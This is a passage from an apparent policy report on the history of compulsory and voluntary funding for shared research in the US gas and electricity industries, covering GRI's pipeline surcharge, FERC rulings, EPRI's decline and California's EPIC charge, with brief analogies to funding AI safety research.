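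The court rejected FERC's approval of three projects. GRI's own figures showed that research on industrial refrigeration would cost customers more than it saved them, and that research on gas-powered vehicles would save existing customers a negligible amount. FERC had defended both partly by arguing that they would make the air cleaner. Wald replied that under the law FERC could count only what customers gained as buyers of gas, not the cleaner air they might enjoy as citizens. Under a similar test, a levy on AI developers or their customers could not pay for research whose main benefit was to protect bystanders, unless the law creating the levy recognised public safety as a benefit in its own right.

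The remaining project aimed to cut pollution by burning gas alongside other fuels. GRI expected it to produce $5.66 billion a year in benefits, of which 8 percent, or about $453 million, would go to existing customers. That seemed enough to cover their costs, but GRI had reduced its estimate of the cost of new demand by more than 80 percent because it thought buyers might not adopt the technology if gas became expensive. It had not reduced its estimate of the benefits. The court ruled that GRI had to discount both if adoption was uncertain, and sent the project back to FERC.

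This mistake came to light because GRI had written down its assumptions. FERC had not asked its staff for a new analysis after the 1989 ruling, and it had refused to let the industrial customers see the documents behind GRI's estimates. The court accepted both decisions. The main evidence that customers would benefit from the research therefore came from GRI, which spent their money.

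## How competition ended the gas surcharge

While industrial customers fought GRI's projects in court, pipelines were losing the ability to collect GRI's surcharge. The surcharge had worked because pipelines sold at the maximum price FERC allowed. A pipeline could add 1.51 cents per Mcf for GRI, and a customer with no alternative had to pay it.

In 1985 FERC began to open pipelines to gas that customers bought from other sellers, and in 1992 it ordered pipeline companies to separate transporting gas from selling it. A factory or distributor within reach of two pipelines could now make the two companies compete on price. A factory whose boilers burned either gas or oil could also use the price of oil to bargain for cheaper gas. Oil prices had collapsed in 1986 and included no charge for gas research.

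FERC set only a maximum rate for transporting gas, so pipelines kept these customers by offering them discounts. Captive customers, who had no alternative supplier or fuel, still paid the full rate. They included most households, since a family cannot easily replace its furnace when gas becomes expensive.

### Why two pipelines quit

Each pipeline still owed GRI its fixed share of the annual budget. Suppose FERC lets a pipeline charge 30 cents per Mcf for transport plus 1.5 cents for GRI, and the pipeline's share of the budget works out to 1.5 cents for each Mcf it expects to carry. A captive customer pays the full 31.5 cents. A factory that could burn oil instead will pay only 28 cents, so the pipeline sends 1.5 cents to GRI and keeps 26.5.

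Turning the factory away would be worse, because the pipeline would lose the 28 cents and still owe GRI the same amount. It could escape the debt only by leaving GRI, and FERC treated membership as voluntary. ANR Pipeline and United Gas Pipe Line complained that discounting had left their stockholders paying charges that customers would not pay, and both resigned effective 1 January 1993. Many others threatened to leave too, according to *Pub. Utils. Comm'n of the State of California* (1994), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on the dispute that followed. If GRI kept its budget the same, each departure would raise the remaining pipelines' shares and give them more reason to leave.

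### Discounting the research charge first

GRI responded with a proposal that FERC accepted for 1993. A pipeline could now take any discount out of the research charge before touching its own rate, and it owed GRI only what it actually collected. If p is the price the customer pays, m the maximum rate without the surcharge, and s the surcharge, then for each unit of gas

GRI receives min(s, max(0, p − m))

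GRI gets whatever the customer pays above the pipeline's own maximum rate, up to the full surcharge. With a maximum rate of 30 cents and a surcharge of 1.5 cents, the two rules compare as follows.

| Customer pays | Old rule: pipeline keeps | Old rule: GRI gets | 1993 rule: pipeline keeps | 1993 rule: GRI gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31.5 cents | 30 cents | 1.5 cents | 30 cents | 1.5 cents |
| 31 cents | 29.5 cents | 1.5 cents | 30 cents | 1 cent |
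| 28 cents | 26.5 cents | 1.5 cents | 28 cents | Nothing |

A discount of less than 5 percent was enough to eliminate GRI's payment. This removed the pipelines' reason to resign, but GRI now bore the loss and could recover it only from captive customers, who paid the full price. If the surcharge is s and a fraction d of the gas moves at a discount that cancels it, the charge on the rest must rise to s ÷ (1 − d) to raise the same sum. With a surcharge of 1.5 cents, captive customers must pay 3 cents when half the volume is discounted and 6 cents when three-quarters is.

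The increase can also lead to further increases. A 3-cent surcharge brings the full price to 33 cents, so a customer who used to pay in full but has an alternative at 32 cents now asks for a discount too.

GRI expected discounts to cost it $43 million in 1993. It proposed to recover that sum through a new charge on "firm" customers, who pay a fixed monthly fee to reserve space on a pipeline. "Interruptible" customers, who accept that the pipeline may cut them off when it is full, did not pay the new charge, although they were the most likely to get discounts.

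FERC approved a settlement for 1994 and 1995 that would raise about half the money from reservation fees and half from a charge on each unit of gas moved. The settlement gave a lower reservation rate to customers whose demand varied widely, such as distributors that supply heating, because they reserve much more pipeline capacity than they use on an average day. The Federal Register's *Gas Research Institute; Annual Application* (1994) lists the rates GRI proposed for 1995. Customers with steady demand would pay 21.8 cents a month for each dekatherm (dth) of daily capacity they reserved, and those with variable demand would pay 13.4 cents. Both would also pay 0.85 cents for each dth delivered.

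A distributor that used an average of 40 percent of its reserved capacity would receive about 12.2 dth a month for each dth reserved. Its reservation charge would be 1.1 cents per dth delivered, and its total charge would be 1.95 cents. A factory with interruptible service would pay at most 0.85 cents per dth, and nothing if it received a modest discount. Before 1993, both would have paid 1.51 cents.

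California's utility commission and Ohio's consumer advocate challenged the change in court on behalf of captive customers. They argued that FERC had no proof that shareholders were bearing the surcharge, and no good reason to expect mass resignations. They said FERC should have kept the uniform charge and dealt with resignations if they happened.

Judge Silberman, who had ruled against FERC in 1989, sided with it this time. He noted that the true burden of the surcharge depended on how much less gas customers would buy when its price rose. But that hardly mattered to the case, because a pipeline that believed it was losing money would leave GRI even if it was wrong. Two had already left, and courts usually defer to an agency's forecasts of how the companies it regulates will behave. Given "the loaded gun the pipelines were pointing at GRI," he wrote, FERC could do little else.

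The state agencies had not challenged the value of GRI's research or argued that FERC could force pipelines to contribute. The D.C. Circuit therefore had to compare what GRI would receive if the pipelines resigned with what it would receive if they stayed and gave discounts. If they resigned, GRI would get nothing from them. With discounts, it would get nothing from the discounted customers for now, but it might be paid again if gas prices rose.

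The ruling did not settle how much of the cost would shift to captive customers. Philadelphia Electric had submitted a study estimating that residential and commercial customers would pay 85 percent of GRI's budget. FERC rejected this figure because the study assumed that industrial customers would pay none of the reservation charge, and the court agreed that FERC did not need to hold a hearing to find a better one.

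### FERC's plan for a compulsory charge

The 1993 rule kept the pipelines in GRI but did not secure its income. GRI had planned to collect $191.7 million through federally regulated rates in 1995 and fell short. Oil & Gas Journal's *GRI cuts budget, slates restructuring program* (1996) reported that GRI then cut its 1996 budget from the $218.8 million FERC had approved to between $170 million and $175 million. It had already reduced its staff by 16, to 247, and planned to eliminate another 25 to 35 jobs. GRI's president, Stephen Ban, blamed "major discounting within the gas industry" and expected collections to get worse.

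In December 1996 GRI proposed to collect part of its money from local distributors, through a charge on the gas that interstate pipelines delivered to them. Many objected that this would again shift costs to distributors and captive customers. FERC called a public conference for March 1997.

The industry agreed that the temporary arrangement had failed but agreed on little else. Jim Dodge, speaking for the American Gas Association, wanted either a compulsory charge that pipelines could not discount or a wholly voluntary programme paid for by GRI's members (Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC asked to solve GRI funding woes* (1997)). John Riordan, who ran the pipeline company MidCon and later headed GTI, wanted distributors to help pay because pipelines earned a shrinking share of what customers spent on gas. Leslie Enoch, speaking for the municipal gas utilities, asked for a return to the simple charge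 on every unit, pointing out that customers benefit from research whether or not they get a discount on transport.

Warren Mitchell of Southern California Gas suggested splitting the programme, with a compulsory charge for research that served consumers generally and voluntary payments for the rest. FERC proposed something very similar on 30 April. Every interstate pipeline would have to collect a charge for core research on all the gas it carried, without discounts. FERC estimated that 88 companies outside GRI would have to add the charge to their prices. A pipeline would therefore have gained nothing by resigning from GRI.

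The $90 million of core projects that GRI had identified would have cost about 0.7 cents per Mcf if spread over 13.2 trillion cubic feet, the volume that GRI's 1992 figures imply. A household using 125 Mcf a year would have paid about 85 cents annually. Including the non-member pipelines would have lowered the charge further.

William Hogan wanted to prevent free riding by making contributions compulsory, and Henry Linden, GRI's founding president, had supported him at the conference. The record since 1993 only partly supports their view, because funding shrank by about a fifth but did not collapse. This was hardly a test of voluntary giving, though, because much of the money still came from captive customers, who had no choice about paying.

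A non-bypassable charge would have stopped pipelines from competing with each other over research costs, since all of them would have owed the same amount, but it would not have protected them from competition with oil. In the earlier example, the factory would still pay no more than 28 cents for transport, so the pipeline would send 0.7 cents to GRI and keep 27.3. FERC had allowed discounting in 1993 partly because pipelines had to compete with fuels that carried no surcharge. Reserving the charge for core research would have reduced this problem.

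Commissioner Santa wanted FERC to give a new justification for the charge. Since GRI's early years, producers had begun to compete for customers, and pipelines had switched from selling gas to transporting it. Santa doubted that arguments from the old market could support what he called an "unprecedented" step, or that a single conference had provided enough evidence for it. He also asked why FERC should oversee the non-core research if paying for it was truly voluntary.

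Santa had a good point about the need for fresh evidence. His comparison with EPRI was weaker, because EPRI's dues had worked for protected monopolies, and the pipelines were no longer protected from competition.

### The 1998 settlement

FERC never adopted its proposal to give GRI a permanent source of money. In August 1997, less than four months after FERC made the proposal, GRI asked it to approve a plan that would make all of GRI's funding voluntary from 2003. The Interstate Natural Gas Association of America (INGAA), the pipelines' trade body, had proposed the plan, and GRI's board had adopted it. GRI may have preferred five years of fairly certain funding to a permanent charge that many of its members would fight. FERC declined to impose the plan because the rest of the industry had not negotiated it, and sent the matter to a settlement judge.

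The settlement, dated 21 January 1998, had much broader support. Pipelines, producers, industrial customers, consumer advocates and many local distributors backed it, and FERC approved it on 29 April. It had these main terms:

- Surcharges would pay for non-core research for three years, through 2000.
- They would pay for core research for seven years, until the end of 2004 at the latest.
- Pipelines could go on discounting the research charge before their own rates.
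- The parties promised not to propose or support a FERC-approved surcharge for GRI after that date.

The schedule was a compromise between those who wanted to keep the surcharge and those who wanted to end it. INGAA's plan would have ended the surcharge two years earlier. A group of East Coast distributors thought seven years was too long. They also objected, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC OKs new GRI funding agreement* (1998), that discounts in some regions would leave customers elsewhere to pay. FERC answered that no party had got everything it wanted and that seven years was reasonable. The Fertilizer Institute, which represented large gas users, later described the settlement as an exchange in which GRI got seven years of guaranteed payments and promised to ask for nothing more.

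GRI also had to prepare for the end of the surcharge. Some pipelines offered to collect voluntary contributions for GRI. Columbia Gas Transmission agreed to add a box to its invoices that shippers could tick to pay GRI more than the settlement required, according to a notice from FERC (1998). Few shippers would have had much reason to pay extra, given the free-rider problem.

### How much of the decline competition caused

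The table gives the best available figure for each year. Most are plans or approved budgets, so GRI may have received less, as it did in 1995.

| Year | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | About $172 million | Estimate: GRI expected a $43 million shortfall, about a quarter of its needs |
| 1994 | About $202 million | Authorised budget, including money from other sources |
| 1995 | $191.7 million | Planned collections through regulated rates; actual collections fell short |
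| 1996 | $170 million to $175 million | Budget after the cuts |
| 1997 | $179.9 million | Planned collections through regulated rates |
| 1998 | $164 million | Funding under the settlement |
| 1999 | $132 million | Funding under the settlement |
| 2000 | $98 million | Funding under the settlement |
| 2001 | $70 million | Cap under the settlement, core research only |
| 2002 to 2004 | $60 million a year | Cap under the settlement, core research only |

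The amounts from 1998 to 2004 add up to $644 million. The Fertilizer Institute put GRI's total recovery under the settlement at $688 million, about 7 percent more, but the two totals may not count the same things.

Until 1998 GRI lost money mainly because customers paid less than the approved charge. The charge per dekatherm of gas moved rose slightly, from a proposed 0.85 cents in 1995 to 0.88 cents in 1997, while GRI cut its budget by a fifth.

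From 1999 the charge itself came down. GRI had expected to collect $163 million from surcharges in 1998, as FERC's *Gas Research Institute; Notice of Annual Application* (1997) records. Steady users were then paying 26 cents a month for each dth of capacity they reserved, plus the 0.88 cents on each dth delivered. FERC's *Gas Research Institute; Notice of Annual Application* (2003) gives the rates for 2004, the last year, as 5 cents and 0.4 cents. If each charge would have produced half of the $163 million, as the 1993 settlement intended, the lower rates would have reduced it to

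$81.5 million × (0.4 ÷ 0.88) + $81.5 million × (5 ÷ 26) = $52.7 million

That is less than the $60 million budget for 2004, so the rate cuts alone can account for the whole fall after 1998, even if discounting did not get worse.

The parties therefore negotiated the end of the surcharge, although competition strongly influenced the terms they would accept. Pipelines could bargain for an end date because they could threaten to resign from GRI, and they wanted to resign because they had to give discounts. But they could resign without losing business only because FERC's rules allowed it. In 1997 FERC had proposed to remove that option by charging members and non-members alike. It had never compelled a pipeline to contribute before, so the parties could not be sure that such a charge would survive in court, and they agreed on a fixed sum and a final date instead.

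The surcharge probably ended a little early. Under the settlement, it would stop as soon as GRI had collected the maximum allowed, and in June 2004 GRI told FERC that it expected to reach that maximum around 1 August.

### GTI asks for the charge back

In April 2000 GRI combined with the Institute of Gas Technology, a research organisation founded in 1941, to form GTI. On 1 July 2004 GTI asked FERC to approve a charge of 0.56 cents per dekatherm from January 2005, to raise $48 million a year for five years. GTI expected the charge to apply to 8.3 trillion cubic feet of gas a year, little more than a third of what Americans used in 2004. It proposed to spend the money as follows:

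| Use | Annual budget | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Local distribution | $19 million | Safer, cheaper and more reliable local networks |
| Transmission | $11 million | Safer and more reliable long-distance pipelines |
| Gas supply | $7 million | Cheaper production and alternative sources |
| Equipment that uses gas | $7 million | More efficient and safer appliances and systems |
| Administration | $4 million | Managing the programme |

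GTI again proposed to let pipelines discount the research charge first, so the new charge would have lost revenue to discounting just as the old one had. GTI assumed that more discounting would cancel out any growth in pipeline traffic.

FERC's *Order on Application for Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program* (2004) lists 46 parties in favour of GTI's application and 21 against, counting companies that filed jointly as one. Supporters included many local distributors, several large pipeline groups, the national association of state regulators, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a pipeline safety agency in the federal Department of Transportation. INGAA and the American Gas Association also supported it, although both had signed the settlement that barred its parties from backing such a charge for GRI.

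Lorenzetti (2004) reported in *GTI debates* that the American Gas Association called the need for funding "urgent" and put the cost at 67 cents a year per household. The Department of Transportation said pipeline companies were spending less on research while their pipes aged. Congress had required a federal pipeline research plan. The plan relied on matching money from industry, some of which GTI's fund could have supplied.

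Gas producers, industrial users and electricity generators led the opposition. The Independent Petroleum Association of America said that GTI had neglected exploration and production and that others could do the research. The association of state consumer advocates and Missouri's utility commission also objected. These opponents mostly represented those who would pay the charge or might have to absorb it. Local distributors, by contrast, could hope to pass it on and would have received the largest share of the research.

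FERC rejected the application on 18 November 2004. It held first that the 1998 settlement bound GTI. GTI argued that it was legally the old Institute of Gas Technology under a new name and had never signed the agreement, but FERC found that GTI was "nothing more than a reconstituted GRI." The two organisations had the same members and directors. GRI's website sent visitors to GTI's, and GTI had managed the research paid for by the surcharge and taken credit for the results. Because GTI had accepted the money, it also had to accept the condition attached to it.

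GTI also relied on a clarification FERC issued in June 1998. The municipal gas utilities had asked not to be bound forever by their promise not to support another surcharge, and FERC had agreed. GTI took this to mean that the promise expired with the settlement at the end of 2004. FERC replied that the clarification applied only if the settlement collapsed early, in which case the parties could have proposed a substitute until the original end date. It reasoned that GTI's reading would have made the final date meaningless.

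FERC's second ground was that GTI had not shown a need for compulsory funding. It noted that GTI was already receiving about $42 million a year for research. Individual pipelines could also ask to recover reasonable research costs in their own rates. None had applied, which FERC found understandable while pipelines could still hope for a surcharge. FERC thought a market-based approach would serve consumers better than the "acrimony" that had accompanied every GRI application.

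This reversed FERC's 1997 judgement that there was little evidence the industry would voluntarily pay for enough research. The $42 million showed that GTI could raise money elsewhere, but not that the money would pay for research with widely shared benefits. GTI had argued that investors rarely funded general improvements in efficiency or emissions because most of the gain went to energy consumers, not the developer. FERC answered that GTI had not shown that private spending on such work was inadequate.

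FERC also argued, less convincingly, that if GTI was right that voluntary support would be inadequate, then forcing the industry and its customers to pay was unjustified. But free riding can keep contributions low even when the research is worth far more than it costs, as in the ten-firm example, so low voluntary support doesn't show that customers don't value the research. FERC also referred to the industry's "consensus in opposition", which is hard to reconcile with its own list of supporters.

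FERC left open the possibility of shared research, or even another compulsory charge, later. Parties that wanted to change the settlement could bring a separate case under the Natural Gas Act, but they would have had to persuade a commission that no longer believed the charge was necessary.

### What replaced the surcharge

No single source replaced the surcharge. GRI already received money from companies and government agencies that shared the cost of its projects. Oil & Gas Journal's *GRI asks FERC to approve gas research program* put the amount expected in 2002 at $27.3 million, alongside $60 million from the surcharge. If none of the $42 million that FERC cited for GTI in 2004 came from the surcharge, GTI had about $102 million a year and stood to lose nearly three-fifths of it.

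By then GTI had raised about $17 million from local gas distributors, though FERC did not say over what period. Pipeline organisations had committed $2 million to $3 million a year. With no single FERC approval covering them all, each distributor needed its state commission's consent to pass the cost on to customers, much as private electric utilities did for their EPRI dues.

Several groups that pooled research money supported GTI's application. Two were non-profits through which distributors fund projects managed by GTI: Operations Technology Development, which works on gas networks, and Utilization Technology Development, which works on equipment that uses gas. NYSEARCH, part of the Northeast Gas Association, also pools distributors' money, and Pipeline Research Council International does the same for pipeline companies. Members of such groups choose work they expect to use, so they are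 more likely to fund a better leak detector, which saves a distributor money, than research that mostly benefits households or the public.

Taxpayers paid for some of the broader work. A spending bill before Congress in August 2004 provided $42 million for gas research at the Department of Energy in the next fiscal year. That was $1 million less than the year before but $16 million more than the White House had requested, so the programme depended on Congress continuing to add money. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 set aside $50 million a year from federal oil and gas royalties for research on deepwater drilling and on gas from difficult rock formations. That programme covered only production, not the pipes and appliances on which GRI had also worked, and Congress ended it in 2013.

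Federal pipeline safety research continued under the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, which Congress created in late 2004. The agency pays for research from its own budget and often requires companies or research groups to contribute. Losing the surcharge therefore removed both GTI's own programme and a possible source of matching money.

GTI survived and renamed itself GTI Energy in 2022. It is now funded by government and private contracts and by voluntary research programmes for companies, including the two distributor groups. Its work has spread beyond gas to hydrogen, carbon capture and other technologies that those funders will pay for.

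## What electricity competition did to shared research

Electric utilities had no surcharge to bargain away. Each could cut its research budget or its EPRI dues at any time, and in the mid-1990s many cut both.

Competition came in stages. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 opened the wholesale power market to new generating companies. In April 1996 FERC ordered utilities to carry other companies' power over their transmission lines at the same cost as their own. By February 1998 every state had considered letting households and factories choose their supplier, and at least 17, with more than half of the country's retail customers, had adopted plans to do so. Under this change, known as restructuring, companies compete to sell electricity over wires that remain a regulated monopoly.

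The owner of the wires could still recover its approved costs from everyone connected to them. A company selling power would now have to pay for its power plant research out of profit, because customers who disliked its price could buy from someone else.

### What the utilities cut

In 1996 GAO asked research managers at 80 electric companies about their budgets and plans. It combined the answers with federal records and found that utilities, EPRI and state programmes had all lost about 30 percent of their research money. The amounts below are in 1995 dollars.

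| | Earlier | 1996 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private utilities' research spending | About $710 million in 1993 (implied) | $476 million | −33% |
| Members' payments to EPRI | $424 million in 1994 | $300 million | −29% |
| Eleven large state programmes | $83 million in 1993 | $58 million | −30% |

Of the 80 managers, 38 predicted further cuts, two predicted increases, and the other 40 expected little change, were unsure or gave no answer. The managers said the main reason for the cuts was that their companies were reducing costs wherever they could before competition arrived. The totals are uncertain because companies had begun to treat their research budgets as confidential, as GAO noted in *Federal Research* (1996).

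Twelve of the 80 companies left EPRI between 1994 and 1996, and most of the others stayed but paid less. If the 80 were typical of EPRI's members and the 12 were of average size, the departures account for about $64 million of the $124 million that EPRI lost, and the remaining members cut their payments by about a sixth. EPRI Journal (1985) gives members' payments for 1984 as $303 million, or roughly $444 million in 1995 dollars, so EPRI was collecting about a third less in 1996 than in 1984, after inflation. Cohen and Sanyal (2005), in *Deregulation, Restructuring and Changing R&D Paradigms in the US Electric Utility Industry*, put the fall in EPRI's budget at 71 percent, but GAO's figures show that EPRI kept 71 percent.

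Research had never been a large expense. The managers told GAO that they had spent about 0.3 percent of their 1994 revenue on it. At that rate, eliminating research would have taken 18 cents off a $60 monthly bill, so the cuts did little to help a utility compete on price. But research was easy to cut, because a utility that stopped it could generate just as much electricity that year, and any loss would appear years later.

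Companies in competitive industries can still spend heavily on research. M. Granger Morgan and Susan Tierney wrote in *Research Support for the Power Industry* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998) that drug, telecommunications and computer companies spent 8 to 10 percent of their sales on it. Those companies could keep much of what they discovered to themselves. Utility managers facing competition wanted the same advantage, and GAO found that they were moving money from shared, long-term work to proprietary projects that would soon lower their own costs. According to Morgan and Tierney, electric and gas companies cut basic research by two-thirds between 1995 and 1996 while spending more on development, the last stage before a technology is ready for use. AI developers also compete hard and spend heavily on research, so the utilities' experience is mainly a warning about work whose results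 a company must share.

GAO did not claim to know what the country lost because of the cuts. Research can take many years to produce benefits, and GAO knew of no single measure that captured its results.

### Cutting before competition arrived

Most of these cuts came before any household could change supplier. In a 2005 paper covering 1989 to 1997, the economists Linda Cohen and Paroma Sanyal tested whether the expectation of competition alone had been enough to cause the cuts. *Powering Progress* (Sanyal and Cohen, 2009) covers 1990 to 2000 and reaches a gloomier conclusion.

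The earlier paper used the annual accounts that nearly 200 private utilities filed with FERC. More than a quarter of the entries for research spending were zero, and the rest ranged from $291 to $81.9 million a year. Because of the zeros, the paper estimated first whether a utility did any research, and then how much. Large utilities and those with active state regulators were more likely to do research, while those that relied on hydroelectric dams or had a merger pending were less likely to.

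To estimate the effect of restructuring, they took advantage of the different speeds at which states moved. A national recession or a change in federal tax should affect utilities everywhere, so a gap that opens between restructuring states and the rest is probably due to something in those states. Measured in natural logarithms, their simplest comparison was:

(change after 1992 in restructuring states) − (change after 1992 elsewhere) = −0.202

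Research spending fell about 18 percent further in the restructuring states. That estimate is less than twice its standard error, so it is suggestive but not strong evidence.

A fuller version separated what a state had done from what its utilities could expect. D measures official action on a scale from 0, for none, to 3, for a law that opened the retail market. P is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the state would have such a law by 1998. Cohen and Sanyal predicted it from conditions in 1993, such as the price of electricity. Leaving out the other variables, they estimated:

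ln(research spending) = 0.315D − 0.494P + …

Compared with utilities in a state with no prospect of competition, those in a state that had done nothing but had an even chance of restructuring would spend 22 percent less on research. Those in a state that had passed a restructuring law would spend 57 percent more. From results like these, Cohen and Sanyal concluded in 2005 that uncertainty had caused much of the decline in research, and that research might recover once the market settled.

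However, the paper had almost no evidence from settled markets. Only Rhode Island had opened its retail market to any customers before 1998, according to the paper's dates. The positive effect of D therefore reflected official orders and new laws more than actual competition.

Sanyal and Cohen, using data to 2000, found instead that utilities cut research sharply when restructuring began or when they expected it. Spending recovered once the new rules became clear, then fell again when the state enacted its restructuring law. Overall, it fell by 78.6 percent after restructuring. A cut of that size would reduce a utility's spending from $5.3 million a year, the average in the 2005 sample among those doing any research, to about $1.1 million.

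Some of that fall may be an accounting effect. In 2005 the two economists left out the years after 1997 because companies such as Southern California Edison were selling their power plants and moving research into affiliates that did not report to FERC. If the later figures have the same gap, some of the research continued unreported. The states that restructured first also tended to have high electricity prices, which gave their utilities another reason to save money. But the finding about expectations does not depend on the statistics alone, since the managers GAO contacted in 1996 described the same behaviour.

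Studies of other countries mostly agree that spending fell, but they disagree about whether innovation suffered. *Energy R&D in Private and State-owned Utilities* (Sterlacchini, 2010) describes a "staggering decline" in energy and electricity research over two decades. *Deregulation, market competition, and innovation of utilities* (Wang and Mogi, 2017) covers nine Japanese utilities from 1978 to 2014. Deregulation reduced their research spending and shifted it towards short-term commercial projects, but their patenting increased. Jamasb and Pollitt likewise concluded from earlier studies that utilities and equipment suppliers had become more productive with less research money.

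Cambini, Caviggioli and Scellato found in *R&D, Patenting and Market Regulation* that research budgets and patenting rose after deregulation in 16 European countries between 1990 and 2009. This contradicts the American result, at least for total spending. But they measured the whole sector, so growth elsewhere in it could hide cuts at the utilities.

Patents are a poor measure of shared research. Companies patent inventions to control who uses them, so patenting should rise when companies move from shared to proprietary work. Cohen and Sanyal note that before 1990 neither EPRI nor the utilities patented their inventions. A patent count would therefore have included nothing from EPRI during its fastest growth.

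Richard Munson and Tina Kaarsberg argued more broadly in "Unleashing Innovation in Electricity Generation" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1998) that regulated monopolies had no incentive to adopt existing efficient generators, and that removing barriers to competition would achieve more than extra research money. They had a good point about adoption. But the gas turbines that new competitors were installing came from aircraft engines, and according to Morgan and Tierney, government research had supplied much of the basic knowledge behind them. Competition can spread such technology quickly once someone else has paid for the early research.

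### Proposals for a compulsory charge

GAO reported two ideas for replacing the lost money: state-run surcharges on retail sales, and a non-bypassable national "wires charge" on electricity entering the grid.

Morgan and Tierney proposed something more ambitious. Congress would require every company that sold or delivered electricity or gas to invest a small amount in basic technology research. For electricity, they calculated that 0.033 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than 0.5 percent of the average price, would raise about $1 billion a year. Americans bought about 3.26 trillion kilowatt-hours in 1998, which gives:

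3,260,000,000,000 kWh × $0.00033 = $1.08 billion

A household using 500 kilowatt-hours a month would have paid about $2 a year. Adjusted for inflation, the charge was a little over half the rate of the electricity tax that the senators proposed in 1971, but it would have raised more than three times what members paid EPRI in 1996.

The government would set how much each company had to spend, and the company would choose where to spend it. A supplier selling 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year would owe $3.3 million. It could give the money to EPRI, GRI or another non-profit research group that met legal standards. If it did not want to choose, it could pay into a fund for research at the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the Environmental Protection Agency. A board of technical experts appointed by the president would decide which programmes qualified and check that companies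 complied. Most of the money would not pass through the Treasury, so Congress could not divert it in a difficult budget year.

This would have stopped companies from free riding, but each would still have had reason to pick the research most useful to itself. The board's eligibility rules would have had to prevent that. Morgan and Tierney thought the mandate would displace little existing research because it would cover only long-term work. They may have been too optimistic, since a utility could have asked EPRI to label part of EPRI's existing programme as basic research, then counted the dues it already paid towards the mandate. Morgan was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and universities stood to receive some of the money.

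President Clinton proposed a charge of up to 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour to match money raised by the states, for a total programme of $3 billion a year. The money would have paid for help for low-income customers, energy efficiency, consumer education and new technologies, but the proposal did not mention basic research. Massachusetts adopted a charge to fund renewable energy that would rise from 0.075 cents in 1998 to 0.125 cents in 2002, and some of the proceeds would help to finance particular power projects.

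Morgan and Tierney doubted that the states could do the job. They expected state officials to want quick results and to face pressure to spend the money at home, so the country would get many small programmes and few strong research centres. Congress adopted neither the mandate they proposed nor a national wires charge, which left the states to try.

### California's charge

California passed its restructuring law in September 1996 and opened its retail market in March 1998. The law required customers of the private utilities to pay for public-interest research through a charge on their electricity use, which was to raise about $62 million a year for four years. The programme soon showed the weakness Morgan and Tierney had predicted. It mainly chose projects that would produce results quickly, partly because it needed results to show at the end of its four years.

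After price spikes and blackouts in 2000 and 2001, California stopped letting more customers switch electricity supplier, but it extended the research charge it had introduced with the competitive market. The legislature let that charge lapse at the end of 2011, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) replaced it on its own authority with the Electric Program Investment Charge (EPIC).

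EPIC now raises $185 million a year, according to CPUC's *Decision Adopting Electric Program Investment Charge Strategic Objectives* (2026). The original $62 million would be worth about $125 million today, so the charge has grown by nearly half after inflation. The three large private utilities deliver roughly 180 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the charge averages about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 50 cents a month for a household using 500 kilowatt-hours. California also spends $24 million a year on gas research, according to Ng's *Highlights from 10 Years of Research and Development* (2025). GTI sought twice that amount for the whole country in 2004.

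The California Energy Commission, a separate state agency, manages $147.26 million of the EPIC money each year, and the utilities manage the remaining fifth. In 2020 CPUC renewed the programme until 2030 but held back the utilities' share because it was dissatisfied with how they chose projects, consulted outsiders and measured benefits. In 2021 it restored their role until 2025, on condition that they improve. In February 2026, after its staff reported significant progress on nine of 11 criteria, it let them continue until 2030.

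The plans for 2026 to 2030 are still going through approval. The Energy Commission's staff recommended their plan for adoption on 17 August 2026. The three utilities filed theirs with the regulator on 26 August, according to the CPUC's *New Filings Week of August 24, 2026*. Pacific Gas and Electric expects its request to raise residential rates by 0.002 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to its *Notice of Pacific Gas and Electric Company's Rate Change Request* (2026). That is about a cent a month for a customer who uses 500 kilowatt-hours.

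EPIC had invested $1.5 billion in 602 projects by the end of 2025. Ng (2026), in *2026–2030 Electric Program Investment Charge Proposed Investment Plan*, adds that private investors put $19.8 billion into projects or companies after EPIC supported them, and calls this a thirteenfold amplification. This does not show that EPIC caused the investment, because a good research manager picks companies that investors would have liked anyway.

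California law allows EPIC to support projects that improve the environment or public and employee safety, as well as those that make power cheaper or more reliable. This avoids the difficulty GRI met in 1991, when a federal court refused to count cleaner air as a benefit to gas customers. But the law also requires CPUC to minimise spending on projects with a low probability of success, which discourages risky early research. EPIC funds applied research, demonstrations and help in bringing technology to market. Its topics for the next five years include cheaper vehicle charging, faster grid connections and wildfire prevention. California has shown that a compulsory charge can survive for almost three decades, but not that it will fund the basic research Morgan and Tierney wanted.

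### How EPRI survived

EPRI survived without a compulsory charge by becoming more like a business. By the end of the 1990s, members could buy research programmes separately instead of paying dues for all of them, so a utility with no reactors no longer had to support nuclear research. EPRI also expanded abroad, and now works with more than 450 companies in 45 countries, according to the World Economic Forum's *Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI)*. It does government work too, and its *Independent Auditor's Report* for 2025 includes a schedule of spending under federal awards.

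Selling programmes separately gives members a reason to stay, but it weakens research whose results anyone can use. Suppose ten utilities each pay $2 million for a programme on plant repairs and $2 million for long-term research. Only subscribers receive the repair results, which are worth $6 million to each. Everyone can use the long-term results, and each utility's $2 million produces $0.5 million in benefits for itself and for each of the other nine.

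| What one utility does | Its net gain |
|---|---|
| Buys both programmes, as the other nine do | $7 million |
| Leaves EPRI while the others buy both | $4.5 million |
| Buys only repairs while the others buy both | $8.5 million |
| Buys only repairs, as the other nine do | $4 million |

A utility does best to stay and pay for both the practical work and the long-term programme when EPRI sells them together. If EPRI sells them separately, each utility does better by dropping the long-term programme, whatever the others do. But if all ten drop it, each ends up with $4 million instead of the $7 million it could have had. Under the old dues, EPRI had therefore used the practical work to support the long-term programme.

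EPRI did little basic research even before the cuts of the 1990s. Morgan and Tierney thought it one of the most successful industry research bodies, but said it had always favoured applied work and had produced nothing comparable to the transistor, which came from AT&T's Bell Laboratories. The cuts fell most heavily on shared and long-term projects, and EPRI replaced the old dues with income from customers who choose what they buy. It still runs a programme for early-stage technology. It has probably preserved shared research on problems utilities already know they have, but much less of the long-term work that the wires charge was meant to save.

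## What the money did for safety and who chose the projects

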